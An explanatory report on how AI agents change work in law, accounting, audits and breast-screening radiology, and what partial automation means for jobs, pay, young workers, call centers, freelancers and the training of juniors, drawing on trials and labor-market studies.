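A brief with perfect citations can still hurt the client. Suppose the dental company sues its phone company over thousands of late reminders. An agent could draft a strong complaint from the contract and the delivery records, but unless someone asked the office manager, it wouldn't know she had told the phone company in a call that late texts were fine. The dental company also has to decide whether to sue at all, since it depends on the same phone company for next week's reminders.

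Good questions from a better model could help draw out the facts of a case. But clients forget facts or don't realize they matter, and some are embarrassed to mention them. The decision to sue belongs to the client, however well an AI agent predicts the result.

AI may help more with facts that are already in the files. The public defenders in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that reviewing evidence is one of the most time-consuming parts of defending a client, and that they often couldn't get through all of it. Some offices already use AI for this. An agent that reviews recordings and documents nobody would otherwise have opened saves the lawyer no time and may add to her work, but the client gets a better defense.

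### Closing the books faster

At the end of each month, an accountant closes a company's books by checking that every payment is recorded and in the right category, and then producing the month's results. In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Jungho Choi and Chloe Xie studied AI software that does much of the routine part of this work. They list its main functions as classifying transactions, recording accruals (income or costs that belong to a month although no money has moved yet) and reconciling accounts. They surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms.

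Accountants who used AI finished the monthly close in about two weeks instead of three, 7.5 days sooner than those who didn't, according to WICPA's *AI can cut monthly financial close time by 7.5 days, study finds* (2026). They also shifted 8.5 percent of their time, or a little over three hours in a 40-hour week, from routine processing to more valuable work, and their reports were 12 percent more detailed. Since a closed month is finished work, the gain seems to have reached the end of the process, unlike much of the gain in coding.

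The users also served 55 percent more clients a week and, as PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports, billed 21 percent more hours. Together, these figures imply about 22 percent less billed time per client. If the accountants had served the additional clients without billing more hours, the reduction would have been 35 percent.

These comparisons don't prove that AI caused the differences, because the firms had chosen to use it. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, cite this problem as a reason for a randomized experiment with about 300 accountants.

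Bookkeeping has automatic checks that law lacks. Every transaction goes into two accounts, so the totals have to balance, and the bank statement shows whether a payment is missing or appears twice. But suppose the dental company pays $3,600 in December for next year's phone service, and the AI records it as a December expense. The totals balance and the payment matches the bank statement, but December's profit is $3,600 too low. An accountant who knew what the payment was for would spread the cost over the following year.

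How well accountants handle such exceptions depends on their experience. Stanford's business school reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept answers even when the software had marked them as uncertain, and their work improved less.

### What an audit adds

An audit gives lenders and investors a reason to believe accounts that the company prepared itself. The auditor of a listed company has to be independent of it. She looks for evidence outside the books, for example by asking the bank to confirm a balance or watching the company count its stock. Choi and Xie measured gains in bookkeeping, which don't show how much faster AI makes an audit.

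AI could extend some of these checks. People usually examine a sample of invoices, while an agent could compare all 100,000 with the delivery records. But if the same model prepared the accounts, it might repeat a mistake about the phone payment when checking them, as a coding agent does when it writes both a program and its tests. Using a different model would help with that, but it wouldn't detect false delivery records, because both models would rely on them.

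Sixty-two percent of the accountants in the survey were concerned about errors and inaccuracy, according to CFO Dive. In a write-up, MIT Sloan calls for clear standards on how people should oversee the software. Until firms have them, reviewers have to decide for themselves how many of the AI's entries to check.

### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

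The ten years have passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that demand for radiologists was growing fast and their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025. Hospitals would hardly pay so much if AI had made most radiologists unnecessary. High pay doesn't rule out an effect from AI, though, because demand for scans may have grown faster than AI could reduce the work on each one.

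O'Donnell and Jones (2026) point out in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary in *Fortune*, that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who position patients and operate the scanners. This shortage is weaker evidence against Hinton, because his prediction was about the doctors who interpret the images.

He was more accurate about image reading than about jobs. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, describes an AI system that, working alone, did better than 61 percent of 101 radiologists on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from earlier studies. On ordinary screening images, AI did about as well as people.

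### A trial with more than 100,000 women

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a screening program that relied on such a system. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one that used AI. In the AI group, the system estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk.

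The number of readings fell by 44 percent. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of the images went to a single reader, which accounts for the drop. At that rate, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45 percent fewer. The saving in hours was probably smaller if the images that went to two readers took longer to read.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without. To count the cancers that screening had missed, the researchers waited up to two years for tumors that appeared between appointments. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

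That difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI was not much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, and their data ruled out an increase of more than 18 percent. AI-supported screening also caught a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, without more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed the women who had them.

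This is strong evidence that AI can take over a measured share of expert work without making the result worse. Programs in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI, although neither was a randomized trial. But the final result came almost five years after the first woman's appointment, whereas a coding agent's developer can learn the same afternoon whether a new version passes its tests. Newer image-reading systems are already on sale by the time a hospital has comparable evidence about an older one.

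### The other 91 percent of the job

Reading screening images is a small part of a breast radiologist's work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centers in Norway, where two radiologists also read each image. They estimated how much time the work took in 2024:

| Work | Full-time radiologists needed | Share of all work |
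|---|---|---|
| Reading screening images | 6.5 | 9% |
| Meetings about doubtful images | 2.9 | 4% |
| Examining women called back | 6.3 | 9% |
| Everything else | 55.0 | 78% |

The last row includes women who come in with symptoms, such as a lump, and need several kinds of examination. A radiologist typically reads a screening image in less than a minute, whereas the researchers allowed an hour for each woman called back.

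If AI replaced one of the two readers for every image, it would halve the reading but cut the radiologists' total work by only about 4.5 percent. Replacing both would cut it by 9 percent, so the same staff could do about 10 percent more. Amdahl's law limits the gain here as it does when coding is a fifth of a developer's day.

AI could also create work if it led to more women being called back for further examination. Norway called back 3.2 percent of the women it screened. If AI raised that to about 4.9 percent, the additional examinations would use up all the time saved by replacing one reader. In MASAI's interim results, the recall rate was 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without. A rise of that size would use up about 0.4 of the 3.3 positions saved in Norway. Hospitals also have to install, test and monitor the system, and radiologists do some of that work.

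Many radiologists spend more of their day reading images than these do, since a CT scan takes much longer to read than a screening mammogram, so the Norwegian percentages don't apply to them. But they also perform biopsies, decide which scan a patient needs and discuss the results with surgeons, and an image-reading system does none of these tasks.

### What ability limits and what the law limits

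Even if AI became much more reliable, some people would still have to sign off on work. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Regulators are making the duty to check AI's work more explicit. Demir reports that California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to declare that its citations are not made up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar new court rule elsewhere.

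A court can tell from a signature whom to hold responsible. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that contained AI-invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge fined two of them but not the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility. Liability can cost far more than a fine. The suspended Cleveland lawyer owed one couple $625,000 for malpractice in a roof dispute that did not involve AI. Sánchez notes that when a doctor follows a system's advice, responsibility may be spread among its developer, the hospital and the user. Hospitals and patients therefore have a reason to want one identifiable doctor to be responsible, even if she rarely changes the result.

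People who represent themselves in court offer partial evidence of whether AI could do the whole job without these rules, because they can file what an AI writes without a lawyer's signature. Many of them have cited invented cases in their filings, so the signature rule is not the only reason lawyers are still needed. But these people often used free chatbots and had no good way to check the answers, so their experience is better evidence of what happens without checking than of what the best legal AI can do.

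In Norway, the limits set by law can be roughly separated from the limits of the technology. Hovda and colleagues think current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act allow AI to replace at most one of the two readers, because a person has to oversee AI decisions in health care. If the law let AI replace the second reader too, that would save another 4.5 percent of the radiologists' work. The other 91 percent would remain, mostly because an image-reading system can't do it.

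The law can also change once there is evidence. In a trial with 900 people, an AI system that detects eye damage from diabetes met the targets for approval by the FDA, the US regulator, without a specialist checking its results. The FDA authorized it in 2018. The system checks only for this damage, and patients with a positive result go on to a doctor.

Requiring a person doesn't always make the result safer. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors solved written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors evidently ignored many of its good answers. GPT-4's score doesn't show that it could have replaced them, because written cases leave out the work of getting the facts from a patient. In other studies, readers had the opposite problem and became much less accurate when the AI gave them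 a wrong suggestion.

Of the limits on AI use, payment has the least evidence behind it. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns less when AI finishes a contract in half the time, unless she raises her rate or finds more clients. The accountants who used AI served more clients and billed more hours, so hourly billing evidently did not keep them from adopting it. American radiologists often earn a fee for each scan they interpret, so they have a reason to want to read scans faster, but no reason to let a hospital buy the interpretation from a software company. None of these studies tested whether paying people differently would have led them to use AI more.

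### What carries over from software

In both radiology and programming, a large gain in one step becomes a smaller gain in the whole job, but for different reasons. Part of the gain from coding agents is lost to review and correction. A mammography system produces a score, and in Sweden it left radiologists with less to read and hardly more to follow up. The gain there shrinks because radiologists spend most of their time on other work. Better drafts or better reviews would help a company with the first problem but would do little for a Norwegian breast center.

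As in software engineering, AI's work in these fields needs an experienced checker. Junior accountants accepted doubtful entries, and junior patent lawyers wrote better drafts without becoming better reviewers. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognize the machine's mistakes. Even experts may lose some of that ability. After doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of unaided examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, though this comes from a single before-and-after study.

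Software developers can retry their work more easily than most professionals. An agent can retry a function until it passes the tests, and the company can then release it to one customer, such as a dental practice, before the rest. Bookkeeping comes closest to this, because an accountant can settle many questions by checking the bank statement and can correct an entry before the month closes. A lawyer can have an agent write ten briefs, but she can file only one, and she learns the judge's reaction too late to choose another.

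Software companies can also be much quicker to change who approves the work. A company that finds its agents make fewer mistakes than its reviewers can stop requiring human review the same day. A hospital or law firm with equally good evidence may first have to persuade a regulator, a court or an insurer, so people in these professions may keep checking work for years after AI has become more accurate than they are.

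## What partial automation does to jobs and pay

People still have to check and finish what AI drafts, but companies may need fewer of them and may pay them more or less than before. Automating part of a job cuts the hours needed for each unit of output. It also makes the output cheaper, so customers may want more of it. Pay depends most on how automation changes which skills are hard to find.

### How much demand has to rise

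Suppose an agent cuts the labor needed for each of the dental company's features by 30 percent. Ten developers who used to finish 100 features a year can now finish 143 (100/0.7). The company still needs all ten only if customers want that many, a 43 percent increase in demand. If they want 120, it needs the equivalent of 8.4 developers, and if they want no more than before, it needs seven.

Price affects whether demand rises that much. If labor were the only cost and the company passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by 30 percent, and customers buying 43 percent more would spend the same total as before. But if labor is half the cost, the price falls by only 15 percent, and each 1 percent off the price would have to raise the amount sold by about 2.2 percent to save all ten jobs. Demand may grow that much if the dental practices want many more features, but a practice that already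 has text reminders won't buy them again.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) relies partly on this effect to argue that an occupation can survive, or even grow, after AI learns to do many of its tasks. It adds that people may keep their jobs because customers want to deal with a person or because an institution needs someone to hold accountable. This reasoning shows only that growth is possible. OpenAI also sells the AI tools that would do these tasks.

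The labor needed to finish a feature has probably fallen by less than 30 percent so far at most companies. Even at the limits of Chen and Stratton's estimates, 13.8 percent fewer engineers would produce 12 percent more output, which is only 23 percent less labor per feature. Slow reviews hold back output, and they may also be protecting jobs.

Total hours can stay the same while work shifts substantially from one group to another. Suppose a feature used to take 50 hours of junior developers' time and 50 hours of senior developers' time, and the agent saves 30 of the junior hours. If demand for features then rises by 43 percent, total hours return to their old level, but juniors work 43 percent fewer hours than before and seniors work 43 percent more. Demand would have to reach two and a half times its old level for juniors to work as many hours as they did before.

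### Why pay can rise or fall

Two kinds of clerk show why automation can affect pay in opposite ways. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both used to do many routine tasks that computers took over. The accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. The inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. This is what happened to them in the United States between 1980 and 2018:

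| | Employment | Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson's explanation assumes that each worker has to do all the tasks in the occupation that haven't been automated. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, people with less training can do the rest, so more of them enter the occupation and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises.

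The pattern held across 303 occupations. The two economists measured expertise by the words in each task description, on the theory that rare words belonging to a particular field indicate specialized work. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have declined because companies had all the bookkeeping they needed. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price, which must also be true for the dental company's developers to keep their jobs.

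For software developers, the theory could predict either lower or higher pay. If writing code was the expert part of the job, agents let more people build software, and developers' pay should fall. If the code that agents write was the easy part, developers are left with reviewing changes and spotting bad assumptions, which fewer people can do, and their pay should rise. Both could happen in the same company, with pay falling for work on simple web pages and rising for work on the scheduling code. In their essay on AI, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson consider it very difficult to know which occupations will thrive.

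Some evidence suggests that AI encourages people to try other occupations' work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that 43.5 percent of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned a task from an occupation other than the user's own. Engineering tasks were among those that many other kinds of workers asked about. The messages don't show whether an engineer would have accepted the results.

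Pay also depends on how much the remaining tasks are worth. In O-ring models, a task becomes more valuable when the work around it improves, but a worker can charge for that value only if few others can do the task and the customer recognizes it. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays a *Guardian* report that listings for cleaning up AI output had risen by 87 percent, while freelancers complained that clients offered low pay. A client who thinks a draft is 80 percent finished may offer a fifth of the old price, even if finishing it takes most of the old hours.

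### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its data to follow 3.5 million to 5 million full-time American employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, using ratings made with GPT-4.

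They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 percent of its old level instead of 110). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, their losses barely affect the total.

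The gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025. The first version of the paper, published that August, gave a figure of 13 percent but used a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the revision that the adjusted estimates have since become more sensitive to the details of the method, and they now emphasize the simpler comparison.

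The first version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper reported that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Yesha Sivan's newsletter. These developers' base pay still grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, although the difference shrank toward the end of the data. Firms may have mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay even if nobody's salary increased. Across all occupations exposed to AI, the researchers found little difference in base pay, but they had no data on bonuses or shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

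Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Between 2022 and 2026, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as elsewhere. The drop in hiring therefore mainly affected young developers looking for their first job.

The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users commonly handed over tasks. Collaborative use was not associated with a decline for young workers, and it was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

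### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates. They made similar adjustments for remote work, which may make beginners harder to train, and for the share of workers with a college degree. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth:

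| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Education | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some effects on office work.

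Education is harder to dismiss. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the gap that remains after all three adjustments could be due to chance. Recent graduates may have learned less during the pandemic, which would hurt the occupations that hire them even without AI. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the true figure is closer to 18 points than to 9.

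Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change that took effect in 2022 made developers more expensive to employ, because American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by leaving out computer occupations and then technology firms. The gap hardly changed, so neither over-hiring nor the tax rule can explain the general pattern.

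That test leaves out software developers, so it can't show why their employment fell. Over-hiring and the tax rule could each have caused much of the 20 percent fall in jobs among young developers, even if AI caused the similar falls in other occupations. The cause is therefore less certain for software developers than for exposed occupations as a group, even though software development has the best records of how AI affects the work.

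Employment in exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The end of the boom can account for 13 points of that fall, but not for the remaining 17 or so.

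### Studies that find little effect

The gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, at 2 percentage points compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Firms in the ADP data are also larger than average, and some young people may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample.

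Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked Danish surveys about chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on workers' earnings or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed American adults that put job losses from AI at about 3 percent. Six percent said they had moved into a job that AI had created, and 9 percent reported a promotion linked to AI. But the poll excluded people who had lost a job and not found another, as well as graduates who had not been hired, so it would miss most of the harm if AI mainly reduces hiring.

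These results are compatible because total employment can remain steady while a small group does worse, especially if employers adjust by not replacing people who leave. None of the studies can yet show how much of the young workers' gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not treat their own results as causal.

### Call centers

Customer service is a useful comparison because companies have used chatbots there for years and can count the calls that no person had to answer. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) estimated that global call center employment in October was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries.

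In the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centers, the employers' association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026. The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy, and its count includes other outsourced office work. Still, the two figures don't contradict each other. Companies may be moving calls from expensive countries to cheaper ones while AI reduces the total, so employment can keep growing in one country even as it falls worldwide.

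The losses may show up in pay rather than unemployment. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call center workers who changed jobs went into other service, sales or office work, usually for less money. Autor and Thompson's reasoning suggests that workers who stay in call centers could earn more if chatbots take the simple calls and leave the angry or complicated ones, or less if AI gives every beginner the right answer to read out. Head counts alone can't show whether pay is rising or falling.

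### What freelancers earn

Freelancers have no employer to keep them on when demand falls, so changes should appear among them early. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures from the November study by OpenAI and Upwork, which compare AI-related projects with others in the same line of work and the same month:

- Fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher.
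- Posted hourly rates were 1.5 percent higher.
- Freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

The bigger budgets therefore seem to pay for more work rather than better-paid work. The hourly figures come from different sets of contracts, but if they applied to the same contract, the freelancer would earn about 43 percent more in total, almost entirely by working longer.

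The two companies have a commercial interest in the findings and are also business partners. Since April 2026, users have been able to search for Upwork freelancers in ChatGPT, according to The AI Economy's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026). HRTech Cube's *Upwork’s Work Marketplace Comes to ChatGPT* adds that the two companies jointly offer freelancers AI training and certificates. The nearly flat hourly rate is more credible because it is an unflattering result for them. Upwork (2026) had earlier advertised that freelancers doing AI work earned 34 percent more per hour. Much of that difference is probably because AI work tends to be in fields that already paid well, such as programming.

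Researchers without a stake in the platform report less encouraging results. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent. A freelancer's education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to care less about a freelancer's qualifications and track record and more about price, as Autor and Thompson would expect when AI takes over expert tasks.

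An earlier analysis, Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, found that after 2022 freelancers in work exposed to AI had 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less, with experienced freelancers losing most. Among employees, the young lost most. This may be because experienced employees have knowledge of their company's code and customers that AI can't easily supply, while experienced freelancers often sell a polished product to strangers. AI can also lower pay in work it doesn't do well. According to Knowledge at Wharton, after ChatGPT appeared, more freelancers began bidding for software projects, where demand had held up better, so programmers faced new competitors.

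### Who will do the finishing work later?

Junior developers traditionally learned by fixing small bugs and writing simple functions, and agents now do much of that work. If companies stop hiring beginners, they may eventually run short of people who can tell a good draft from a bad one.

Beginners' work is becoming scarcer in some places. Besides the fall in hiring at the ADP firms, Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for all projects. The entry-level share had already dropped from nearly 15 percent in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025. Clients asked for expert experience in nearly half of the new AI-related IT projects. These are third-party counts, and they don't show how many clients had begun to do small jobs themselves with AI.

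An employer has a clear reason to train fewer junior developers. Suppose a junior developer costs the dental company $80,000 a year, plus $20,000 of her senior colleagues' time. If she does routine work worth $90,000, training her costs the company $10,000 a year. Once an agent can do the same work for $10,000, her work is worth no more than $10,000, and training her costs $90,000 a year. The company gets this money back only if she stays once she is skilled, and a competitor that trained nobody can offer her a higher salary.

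If companies hired fewer juniors, a shortage of experienced people would take a long time to appear. In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 senior developers, 50 retire each year and are replaced by 50 developers who were hired as juniors eight years earlier. If companies start hiring a fifth fewer juniors, the number of seniors stays the same for eight years, then falls by 10 a year, reaching 900 in the eighteenth year. Once senior salaries rose enough to make training attractive again, the new juniors would still need eight years to become senior.

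No one has observed such a shortage, and it may never come. Agents are improving so quickly that they may do most of the checking within eight years, and fewer trained people would then be needed. Beginners may also learn faster with an AI tutor that can explain any line of code as often as they need. The trial with patent lawyers gives little support for this, since the juniors wrote better drafts but did not become better reviewers.

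The worry also assumes that people can learn to judge code only by writing a lot of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge from practice and mentoring, which suggests that employers value that knowledge. But the finding doesn't show that routine work is the only way to acquire it. A company could test this by having some juniors review agents' drafts from the first week, starting with drafts that contain known mistakes, and comparing them after two years with juniors who wrote the code themselves.
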